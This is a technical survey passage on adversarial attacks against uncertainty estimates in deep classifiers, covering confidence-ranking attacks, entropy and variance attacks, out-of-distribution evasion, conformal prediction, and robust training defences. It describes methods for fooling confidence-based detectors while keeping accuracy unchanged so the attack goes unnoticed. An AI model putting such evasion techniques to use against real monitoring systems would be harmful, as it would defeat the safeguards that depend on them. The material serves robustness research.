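An attacker who knows which predictions are wrong can lower the model's confidence when it is right and raise it when it is wrong. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such an attack, which takes one step along the sign of the confidence gradient. If the step changes the predicted class, the attack halves it and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays exactly the same, and a defender who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

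Making a wrong prediction look more certain than a correct one requires much smaller changes to the images than causing a misclassification does. Suppose a correct prediction has a margin of 2 and a wrong one has a margin of 1.5, both with gradients of length 4. Changing each image by slightly more than 0.0625 can make the wrong prediction's margin larger than the correct one's, while flipping the correct prediction would take a change of 0.5.

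Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker did not know the target's weights, so it used the gradients of substitute networks. The table gives the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates.

| Model and score | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 | Random order |
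| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, softmax | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| EfficientNetB0, softmax | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 22.3% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 9.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Five ResNet50s, average softmax | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% | 22.4% |

For EfficientNetB0, a perfect ranking would score 2.7%, and one that put every error first would score 56%. At a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, its score was still slightly better than random order, while ResNet50's was much worse. This is probably because the substitute networks were also ResNet50s. The five-network ensemble scored 18.2% at this budget when its substitutes had other architectures, compared with 27.9% when they were ResNet50s. The smallest budget is about an eighth of one brightness level, which is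 too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

An attacker with full access to EfficientNetB0 did far more damage. With a budget of 0.005, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. Since the network misclassifies only 22% of the images, this is close to the worst possible ranking of predictions by confidence.

Attackers often did not need to target the uncertainty score directly. When larger perturbations were allowed, Galil and El-Yaniv damaged the dropout entropy more by attacking the softmax confidence of a single pass with dropout off than by attacking the entropy itself. They found the same with SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-10, one version made errors on 0.67% of the images it accepted. An attack on the rejection output raised this to 7.7%, and an attack on the softmax confidence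 raised it to 8.3%.

The attack needs the true labels, which an attacker may not have for a large set of images. A second accurate model could supply approximate labels. Some attackers don't need labels. For example, someone who wants a lender to approve bad loans can raise the confidence of every approval, whether or not it is correct.

### Attacks on predictive variance and entropy

Ledda and colleagues designed attacks that don't use labels. Their most effective attack on dropout networks and ensembles raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts. It lowered variance more than an attack that minimised variance directly.

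An attacker can lower the variance without changing the prediction by pushing its average probability toward 1, because numbers between 0 and 1 with mean p̄ have a variance of at most p̄(1 − p̄). Once the average probability reaches 0.999, the variance can't exceed 0.001, however different the sampled networks are. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the dropout detector used the same effect. Because that attack changed the prediction, it first had to move the image across the decision boundary, which temporarily raises the variance.

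The experiments used CIFAR-10, 150 steps of PGD and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. At the largest budget, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to around 10⁻⁶, and the variance of networks trained with dropout fell to around 10⁻⁴. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested, but Galil and El-Yaniv had found them more resilient than single networks.

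The two comparisons measure different things. Galil and El-Yaniv used a one-step attack and measured the ranking of right and wrong answers, with a single network as the baseline. Ledda and colleagues used a many-step attack and compared the remaining variance with dropout's. An attacker can optimise against all five members of an ensemble, but not against the new networks that dropout draws at test time. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles would do better.

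They also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Its uncertainty is naturally high along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly, and minimising the variance hardly affected the uncertainty there. They instead pushed the predictions for all pixels towards one class, usually the background, with a budget of 2/255. This removed both the edges and their uncertainty from the prediction.

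*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats raising and lowering uncertainty as one problem. The attacker chooses a target prediction, such as equal probabilities for all classes, and looks for the permitted input whose averaged prediction is closest to it. In one experiment, a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST digits was tested on both digits and images of the letters A to J. Without an attack, the entropy of its predictions was low for digits and high for letters.

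With a Euclidean budget of 0.5 (about 4.6/255 per pixel if spread evenly), the attack could raise the entropy of digits enough to make entropy nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, though at this budget it also nearly removed the difference between the two. Raising entropy is probably easier because any one of nine rival classes can make the model unsure, while a confident prediction requires one class to outscore all the others.

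The attacker doesn't need the exact model. In one test, an attacker tried to change both the mean and the spread of a Bayesian network's prediction of wine quality from 11 measurements. The attack worked about as well without the exact model, when the attacker built it on a network with a different architecture or on one trained with a third of the data. It worked much less well when the attacker knew only the seven least informative measurements.

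### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Uncertainty scores also help detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. The model should reject such an input because none of its possible answers is right. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on unfamiliar images that further raises the probability of the model's most likely class.

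They trained models on MNIST and tested them on letters with a max-norm budget of 0.1, and trained others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers with a budget of 0.016, or about 4/255. A model rejected an image if its highest class probability was below 0.9. Besides ensembles, they tested three methods that need only one network. DUQ measures how close an image's features are to a central point for each class, while DUE and SNGP apply a Gaussian process to the features. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected:

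| Method | Letters, clean | Letters, attacked | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 44% | 26% | 53% | 43% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 65% | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% |

No method was reliable on both tasks. DUE failed completely on letters but resisted the attack fairly well on house numbers. DUQ's rejection rate for house numbers fell to 4% when the budget rose to 0.063.

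The results overstate the ensembles' robustness, because the attack on them used a single gradient step while the attacks on the other methods used ten. When the budget for house numbers rose to 0.063, the ordinary ensemble's rejection rate went up to 76%. The best attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, so the single step must have overshot. The test also contained only unfamiliar images, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The adversarially trained ensemble's 98% may therefore partly reflect low confidence in general.

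Ledda and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and attacking only the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget grew, dropout networks and ensembles began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. It needs labelled calibration examples that the model did not train on and a score s(x, y), such as 1 − p(y | x), that is high when label y fits input x badly. For 90% coverage with 999 calibration examples, the threshold q is the 900th smallest calibration score. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is at most q.

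The proof depends only on ranks. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 900 with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or poor, though a poor model produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of input and higher for others.

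The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint probability. An attacker who alters only the test input violates this assumption. Suppose q is 0.8, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If an attack lowers the true label's probability from 0.7 to 0.05 and raises a wrong label's to 0.9, the set contains only the wrong label. Coverage can fall close to zero when PGD makes a network misclassify nearly every image. An attacker can also raise the probabilities of several wrong labels to 0.2, which leaves coverage intact but makes the set less useful.

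A robust version of conformal prediction needs a limit Δ on how much an attack can raise the score. If s(x, y) ≤ q for the clean input, then s(x′, y) ≤ q + Δ for the attacked input, so raising the threshold to q + Δ restores the 90% coverage. Randomised smoothing provides such a limit. If p is a label's average probability when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input, then an attack with Euclidean norm at most ε can raise the score −Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ε/σ.

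The drawback is that the sets get larger. Suppose σ is 0.5 and calibration puts the threshold at 10%, so the set contains every label with a smoothed probability of at least 10%. An image has six possible labels, with smoothed probabilities of 80%, 8%, 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%.

| Euclidean budget | Minimum probability for inclusion | Labels in the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 4 |
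| 0.5 | 1.1% | 5 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 6 |

At a budget of 1, the set contains every label, so it is uninformative. This loss of information also affects clean images, because the method can't detect which inputs an attacker has changed. Estimating p from a finite number of noisy copies adds a further margin of error.

The robust guarantee also covers only whether the true label is in the set, so an attacker can still add labels and create extra work for a person who has to check them. With a budget of 0.25, an attack can raise the fifth label's smoothed probability from 2% to as much as 6%, which adds that label to the set.

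### Does adversarial training protect the score?

Adversarial training keeps the predicted class stable mainly by making the class scores less sensitive to the input. The formula for ∇ₓH implies that the entropy should also become less sensitive. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that networks trained this way need no separate defence for their uncertainty.

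Their theory concerns two classes. Let r be the true probability of class A for an input, and a the probability that the model gives it. Ordinary training has its lowest loss at a = r. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by an amount b, so the expected loss is

−r log(a − b) − (1 − r) log(1 − a − b).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = r − b(2r − 1).

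With r = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the model outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.573. Adversarially trained models should therefore be underconfident, so an overconfidence attack has to lower the entropy from a higher starting point. An underconfidence attack can reach the maximum entropy only at the decision boundary, and for most images a robust model keeps that boundary out of the attacker's reach.

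The derivation treats b as fixed, although training also reduces it. It fails for images with one clear label: if r = 1, the second term of the loss disappears, and the best output is as close to 1 as possible rather than 1 − b. Underconfidence alone also does not make the entropy more stable. The factor z · p(1 − p) is 0.045 at a probability of 0.99 but 0.20 at 0.74, so the same small change in the log-odds changes the entropy over four times as much for the less confident prediction. Any protection must therefore come from the smaller gradient.

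To test the claim, Ledda and colleagues measured the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget. They ran 150 steps of PGD in each direction against 23 adversarially trained classifiers from a public benchmark, using 8,000 images per dataset. They considered the result for one CIFAR-10 model unreliable because its gradients may not guide the attack correctly. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, or 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy for ten classes. For the eight ImageNet models, with a budget of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats, or 20% to 33% of that dataset's maximum.

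A model's resistance to misclassification only roughly predicted its span. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to have smaller spans, but the rank correlation across the 14 models was about 0.44. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span had a robust accuracy of 52%, while the one with the largest had 64%.

Most of the models were underconfident. The one with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 classified 93% of clean images correctly, but its confidence was on average 27 percentage points too low. An overconfidence attack reduced this gap to 19 points, and it reduced another model's gap from 14 points to zero. An attack can therefore improve a model's average calibration, so calibration is an unreliable way to detect attacks. Four of the eight ImageNet models became overconfident, one of them by 28 points.

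None of the 23 classifiers had ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the stability comes from adversarial training. The journal version by Ledda and colleagues (2025) adds a comparison of two networks that label every pixel. With a budget of 8/255, the average span was 2.64 for the ordinary network, out of a maximum of 3.04, and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The networks also have different architectures, which may explain some of the difference.

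Galil and El-Yaniv had attacked an adversarially trained model and reached the opposite conclusion, that the training gave no significant protection. Both results can be right, because a small span does not guarantee a stable ranking. If a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.9 and a wrong one has 1.2, an attacker can reverse their order by raising the first by 0.16 and lowering the second by 0.16, which a span of about 0.35 for each image could allow. Adversarial training can therefore prevent extreme scores but leave selective prediction vulnerable, especially if the model's low confidence puts the scores of right and wrong answers close together.

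Robust training also gives only partial protection on unfamiliar images. For six robust CIFAR-10 models, entropy separated familiar images from new CIFAR-100 classes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When an attacker lowered the entropy of the new images with a budget of 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the models and to 0.35 for the sixth. Even without an attack, the same five were poor at recognising MNIST digits as unfamiliar, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78.

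### Training aimed at the uncertainty

Adversarial training can also include the uncertainty in its objective. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) do this for CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. They found that CLIP was often less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. This happened on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of only 1/255, and the trend was the same on several other datasets.

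Earlier defences for CLIP mostly pulled the attacked image's features towards the description of the correct class. Lu and colleagues argue that this ignores how the image relates to the other classes and how strong the similarities are overall. The softmax discards this overall strength. If one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to two descriptions and another has 0.20 and 0.10, the softmax gives both images the same probabilities, although the second matches both descriptions less well.

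To keep this information, they convert each similarity into an amount of evidence,

αₖ = exp((similarity to class k + 1) / 0.07),

and use the αₖ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The proportions between the αₖ give the expected probabilities, and their sum α₀ shows how concentrated the distribution is. With C classes, the epistemic score is C/(α₀ + C). In the example, every αₖ is about four times larger for the first image, so the second has the higher epistemic uncertainty.

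Their training method adjusts CLIP's image encoder to align the whole Dirichlet distribution under attack, rather than only the correct class's score. On 16 single-label datasets and one multi-label dataset, they report better calibration under attack, competitive robust accuracy, and little loss of accuracy on clean images.

The epistemic score is useful only for comparisons. For ten classes with similarities around 0.2, α₀ is in the hundreds of millions and the score is below one in ten million, which can't mean the model has almost no epistemic uncertainty. The constant 0.07 sets this scale, and it comes from common practice in training such models rather than from data about CLIP's errors.

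*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* makes the attacker part of the probability model. It assumes a distribution p(x′ | x, w) over the altered inputs x′ that an attacker might produce from a clean input x, given the network's weights w. At test time, the defender can use this distribution to consider which clean inputs could have led to the observed x′ and average the predictions for those inputs.

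Suppose a clean input is either 0 (class A) or 1 (class B), with equal probability. The defender observes 0.4 and assumes that the attacker adds Gaussian noise. The probability of class A is 92% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 60% if the standard deviation is 0.5. The model's uncertainty thus depends on the attack strength the defender expects, which none of the scores above take into account. Randomised smoothing is a special case of this approach.

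The calculation takes a lot of computing for real images. In its simplest form it compares x′ with every training image, and for attacks such as PGD there is usually no formula for p(x′ | x, w). The framework therefore also has a training version, in which the network learns from simulated attacks and then makes predictions in the ordinary way. Training maximises the average probability of the true label over the possible attacks on each image. Standard adversarial training is the limiting case with a single set of weights and an attacker who always makes the most damaging change.

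Averaging the predicted probabilities over possible attacks gives a lower loss than using the worst attack. If the true label has a probability of 0.9 under one attack and 0.1 under an equally likely one, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, while adversarial training would use the loss of 2.30 from the second attack. Training on a range of attacks gave some protection against kinds not used in training. But an attack that is rare under the assumed distribution has little influence on training, and a real attacker can use it every time.

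## If the two were one problem, what else should be true?

If adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation are one problem, a sound model should be unsure wherever a small change to the input would change its answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) state this view most directly in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*. They argue that a model fails when it is confident despite unstable predictions around an input, and that overconfidence on ambiguous inputs is a form of the same failure.

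Let r(x) be the length of the smallest change to x that alters the predicted class. The view requires high uncertainty at x whenever r(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest change an attacker can make. A model that met this requirement at every input would detect every successful attack. If an attacker moves x to x′ and the predicted class changes, then moving back to x changes it again, so r(x′) ≤ ε and uncertainty must be high at x′. By Tramèr's theorem, such a model could be turned into a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2. Current image networks are therefore unlikely to meet the requirement and still be confident on most clean images.

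The requirement holds in only one direction, because a model can be uncertain without being sensitive to small input changes. For example, a model that predicts fair coin tosses should always give heads a probability of one half. Its prediction is as uncertain as possible, but changing its input has no effect on the output.

Real networks fall short of the ideal, but their adversarial vulnerability and poor uncertainty estimates could still have a common cause. If so, confidence should be least accurate on the inputs that are easiest to attack. Measures of robustness and uncertainty should also rank predictions in a similar order, and training that improves one property should improve the other.

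### Calibration on easily attacked inputs

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the link between adversarial robustness and calibration on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each clean test image, they used a Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that alters the prediction. They sorted the images by this distance into ten equal-sized groups and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group.

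The networks were both less accurate and less confident on images that were easier to attack. But their confidence still exceeded their accuracy in every group, generally by the most for the easily attacked images and by almost nothing for the hardest to attack. The ImageNet network was an exception, because its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suspect that more training data and less overfitting explain this.

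They also trained five networks independently and found that the easily attacked images had much higher predictive variance on all three datasets. This comparison links variance and sensitivity across individual inputs, which Ma and Ying's gradient measurements couldn't do.

But both patterns could arise simply because the images are near a decision boundary. Such images are easy to attack, and their class probabilities are close together, where predictive variance tends to be high.

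A uniformly overconfident network would show a similar calibration pattern. Suppose a two-class network's log-odds are everywhere twice what they should be. When the correct log-odds are 4, confidence is 99.97% and accuracy is 98.2%, a gap of about 2 points. When they are 1, confidence is 88% and accuracy is 73%, a gap of 15 points. When they are 0.1, near the decision boundary, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points, which might explain the ImageNet exception. A stronger test of the shared view would compare images with the same confidence but different attack distances.

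Qin and colleagues used the link to improve calibration. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this target and divides the rest among the other classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Their method gives each of the ten groups its own target tᵣ and adjusts it after every pass through the training data:

tᵣ ← tᵣ − α · (confidence − accuracy),

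where α is a step size and the method measures confidence and accuracy on validation images of similar attack difficulty. If confidence in a group is 85%, accuracy is 75% and α is 0.1, the target falls by 0.01.

The table gives the expected calibration error in percent. The results on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage come from a different network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
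| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – |
| Label smoothing, one fixed target | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 |
| Label smoothing, one adjusted target | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 |
| Label smoothing, ten adjusted targets | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 |

The method with ten adjusted targets differs from the method with one only in grouping by attack difficulty. The grouping clearly helped on CIFAR-10, especially on corrupted images, and helped less on CIFAR-100. It also made predictions more consistent between training runs. So attack difficulty contains useful information about where a network is overconfident.

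The method doesn't combine easily with ensembles. On corrupted ImageNet images, an ensemble of networks trained this way had an error of 5.1%, compared with 4.2% for an ensemble of ordinary ones. Averaging usually lowers confidence already, so the smoothing may have lowered it too much. When Qin and colleagues set the targets from the ensemble's averaged predictions instead, the error was 4.0%.

Temperature scaling is evidence that the two are not one problem. It divides all of a network's class scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. This cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10 by two thirds. But it never changes which class has the highest score, so the decision boundaries don't move and every image is as easy to attack as before.

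### Do robustness and uncertainty rank predictions alike?

In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) compare the two as ways of finding unreliable predictions. They study robustness to changes in the model's probability distribution, which they explicitly distinguish from adversarial robustness. Their result therefore applies only by analogy to the view that adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation are one problem.

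They use naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate a joint distribution P over classes and features and treat the features as independent within each class. To measure the robustness of a prediction, they mix P with an arbitrary other distribution Q,

(1 − t) · P + t · Q,

and find the smallest share t at which some choice of Q changes the predicted class.

A medical example shows how this differs from uncertainty. Suppose the joint probability of a patient's features is a with the predicted disease and b with the runner-up. The most damaging Q puts all its probability on these features together with the runner-up. The prediction then changes at

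t = (a − b) / (1 + a − b).

If 10% of patients have these features and 90% of those have the predicted disease, then a − b is 0.08 and t is 0.074. If only 0.1% of patients have the features, t is 0.0008. The class probabilities are 90% and 10% in both cases, so the entropy is the same, but the prediction for the common features tolerates over 90 times as much error in the model.

Detavernier and De Bock ranked the test examples of 14 tasks by entropy and by two robustness measures, rejected the least reliable examples first, and averaged the accuracy over all rejection rates. Entropy gave higher average accuracy than the first robustness measure on 11 tasks and lower on three. The second robustness measure, designed for naive Bayes, did better than entropy on six tasks.

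They then took a weighted average of each example's positions in the two rankings, with weights chosen on the training data. Combining entropy with the first robustness measure gave the best result on eight tasks and tied with entropy on one. The combination beat the better single measure by at most 1.4 percentage points, and on a survey about healthy ageing it did worse than either measure alone.

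The rankings should differ, because this kind of robustness is how much error the model can contain before a prediction changes, while epistemic uncertainty is how much error it probably contains. A prediction is reliable if the first amount is larger than the second, so each measure supplies information that the other lacks.

Yin and colleagues' detector for adversarial text offers more direct evidence, because it masks words to measure sensitivity to changes in the input. Masking worked better on some tasks and dropout variance on others. Combining them improved detection, which suggests that sensitivity and predictive variance rank texts differently.

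### Does training for uncertainty make a model robust?

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tested whether discouraging confident predictions makes networks harder to attack. One of their methods subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the training loss:

−log p(y) − λ · H(p), with λ = 2.

With ten classes, this loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of about 33% to the correct class and about 7% to each of the others. Their network was 95% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so a network that reached this minimum would be underconfident by about 60 percentage points. The method lowers a network's confidence, but that doesn't necessarily improve its uncertainty estimates. They also tested label smoothing with an equally low target.

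The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The attacks in the last column used images computed on another network.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps, 16/255 | Transferred, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Entropy term | 94.7 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Label smoothing | 95.2 | 46.1 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
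| Adversarial | 86.5 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Adversarial with entropy term | 87.9 | 53.9 | 46.0 | 19.6 | 65.8 |

Label smoothing looked almost as good as adversarial training against ten steps of PGD, but forty steps removed nearly all of its apparent robustness. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so the shorter attack could reach the edge only if it hardly ever changed direction. The results on transferred images had already indicated a problem, since an attacker who can follow the target network's own gradients should do better than one who can't. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) had similarly found that an entropy term helped against attacks that used the network's gradients but not significantly against transferred ones.

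The entropy term did help when Jin and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, and the gain was larger at 16/255, twice the training budget. They also attacked the combined network using smoothed labels in the attack's loss, to allow for the unusual training. This lowered its accuracy at 8/255 to 45.05%, just below the 45.21% of TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. At 16/255, the combined network was still more accurate than TRADES and about seven points more accurate than standard adversarial training.

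They explain the difference by measuring the gradients of the class scores. The entropy term makes these gradients more than ten times smaller, but it also shrinks the margins. Halving both the margin and the gradient leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged, so the relevant quantity is the margin divided by the size of the gradient. Its average was 0.19 for ordinary training, 0.64 for adversarial training and 2.81 for the entropy term alone.

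The network trained with the entropy term alone scores better on this measure but was less robust. Under an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it kept only 17% accuracy, compared with 59% for adversarial training. Its gradient is small at the image but changes quickly nearby, so the actual change in its scores differed from the linear prediction by 53 times the predicted change, compared with about five times for adversarial training. A network can therefore have low confidence and a small gradient at one point and still be highly sensitive a short distance away.

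### Training on uncertain or less certain examples

Another approach uses uncertainty to choose the training examples. *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022) replaces the usual attack in adversarial training with one that looks for the highest predictive entropy within the perturbation budget. The network then learns to give the perturbed image its original label.

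The two attacks differ mainly in where they stop. For two classes and a correctly classified image, lowering the log-odds of the predicted class raises both the loss and the entropy until the image reaches the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, the loss keeps rising but the entropy falls.

Suppose one class lies around −1 on a line, the other around +1, and the correct boundary is at 0. With a perturbation budget of 1.5, a standard attack moves a positive example from +1 to −0.5, and the network learns to label a point on the negative side as positive. An entropy attack stops at the network's current boundary, so training can use larger budgets.

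The table compares robust accuracy, in percent, under AutoAttack. The smaller and larger max-norm budgets are 0.05 and 0.2 for FashionMNIST and 0.01 and 0.03 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Standard, smaller budget | Entropy, smaller budget | Standard, larger budget | Entropy, larger budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented training images | 72.9 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 37.1 |
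| House numbers | 75.7 | 79.3 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 73.9 | 74.9 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

Entropy attacks gave better robustness at the smaller budgets but usually worse at the larger ones. They also tended to preserve more clean accuracy. Since an entropy attack closely resembles a standard attack that stops at the decision boundary, these results provide little evidence about whether good uncertainty estimates produce robustness.

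In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) study robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images late in adversarial training but falls on new ones. They noticed that the overfitted networks were very certain about the adversarial examples they trained on.

The method measures certainty by the variance of the scores across classes for one image and one network, which differs from predictive variance. Each training step first adjusts the weights to lower this certainty on adversarial images. It then creates new adversarial images with the adjusted network and trains on those.

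On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.7% to 42.8% at the end of training, and from 45.7% to 48.2% at the best point during training. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. Lowering confidence or raising entropy instead helped too, but less.

When Zhang and colleagues lowered the certainty of an overfitted network by increasing amounts, its robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Adjusting the weights too far changes the network so much that the adversarial images it produces are less useful for training.

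Evidence on whether robustness improves uncertainty estimates on clean images is also mixed. Qin and colleagues' comparison includes a form of adversarial training that assigns less confident labels to adversarial images. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 2.37%, slightly lower than ordinary training's 2.49%, but on CIFAR-100 it was higher, at 7.95% compared with 6.11%. Most of the adversarially trained classifiers in the previous section were underconfident.

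Ledda and colleagues point out that robustness to misclassification hinders attacks that raise a model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, but not attacks that lower it, which move the input away from the decision boundary.

*An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) reports that several regularisation techniques improved large classifiers' accuracy, robustness and uncertainty estimates together. This is consistent with robustness and uncertainty estimation being one problem, but techniques that reduce overfitting could improve all three even if the two had no special connection.

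### Features that must respond, but not too much

The view that robustness and uncertainty estimation are one problem faces a conflict when uncertainty is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. To recognise such an input, a network needs features (the outputs of its inner layers) that respond to what is unusual about it, but robustness requires features that respond little to small changes.

Classification training doesn't encourage a network to keep information that doesn't help it predict the class. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a task with two inputs, each usually between −3 and 3, in which the class depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second input, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). If the inputs are medical measurements, a value of 1000 should raise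 an alarm. If the second input is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is correct. Nothing in the training data shows which case applies. The paper uses the term "feature collapse" for the mapping of unfamiliar inputs to familiar features.

Their method, DUQ, compares an image's features with a central point for each class. It turns the distance d to each point into a value K = exp(−d²/2s²), where s is a length scale, and treats the image as unfamiliar if every K is low. To prevent feature collapse, training adds a penalty on the input gradient of the sum of these values:

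λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ K‖² − 1)².

A two-sided gradient penalty penalises gradients shorter than 1 as well as longer ones. A one-sided penalty limits only long gradients, so a function that ignores its input incurs no penalty. On a two-dimensional test problem, the two-sided penalty made the network certain near the training data and uncertain elsewhere, and the one-sided penalty worked much worse.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty affects only one direction at each input. For an image with 784 pixels, it leaves the features free to collapse in the other 783. It also conflicts with the classification loss. That loss pushes the correct class's K towards 1, but K has a maximum there, so its gradient is zero. An image exactly at its class's central point and far from the others would incur almost the full penalty λ.

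In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), DUQ at first failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The researchers blamed the gradient penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Training then worked with careful tuning, but was still less stable than with competing methods.

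### Two-sided Lipschitz constraints

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, set out the conflicting demands in one condition. If h(x) is the list of features for input x, then for any two inputs

L₁ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The upper limit is the usual Lipschitz constraint. The lower limit prevents feature collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have different features. SNGP applies a Gaussian process to these features, so uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

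To meet the condition, SNGP combines spectral normalisation with residual layers h(x) = x + g(x), which add a correction g(x) to their input. If g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1, it changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction a, so each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. For ten layers with a = 0.1, the limits are L₁ = 0.35 and L₂ = 2.6. With a = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, which are too loose to be of much use.

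The two limits can work together against an attacker. Suppose a detector flags an input if its features are further than a threshold from those of every training image. An attacker who changes a training image by at most ε moves its features by at most L₂ε. An unfamiliar image at a distance D from all the training images is still at least D − ε away after an attack, so its features are at least L₁(D − ε) away. One threshold can separate the two cases if

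D > (1 + L₂/L₁) · ε.

With ε = 0.5 and ten layers with a = 0.1, unfamiliar images have to be at least 4.2 away from the training images. With a = 0.5, they would have to be about 29,500 away, which is impossible because two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels can be at most 55 apart.

This guarantee conflicts with the shared view, because an adversarial example is within ε of a familiar image, so the detector should accept it. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) contrasts distance from the training data with distance from the decision boundary, the more traditional basis for uncertainty. Under the shared view, a network should be uncertain near the boundary even when the input closely resembles the training data. For such inputs, only the upper limit keeps a distance-aware network's answer stable.

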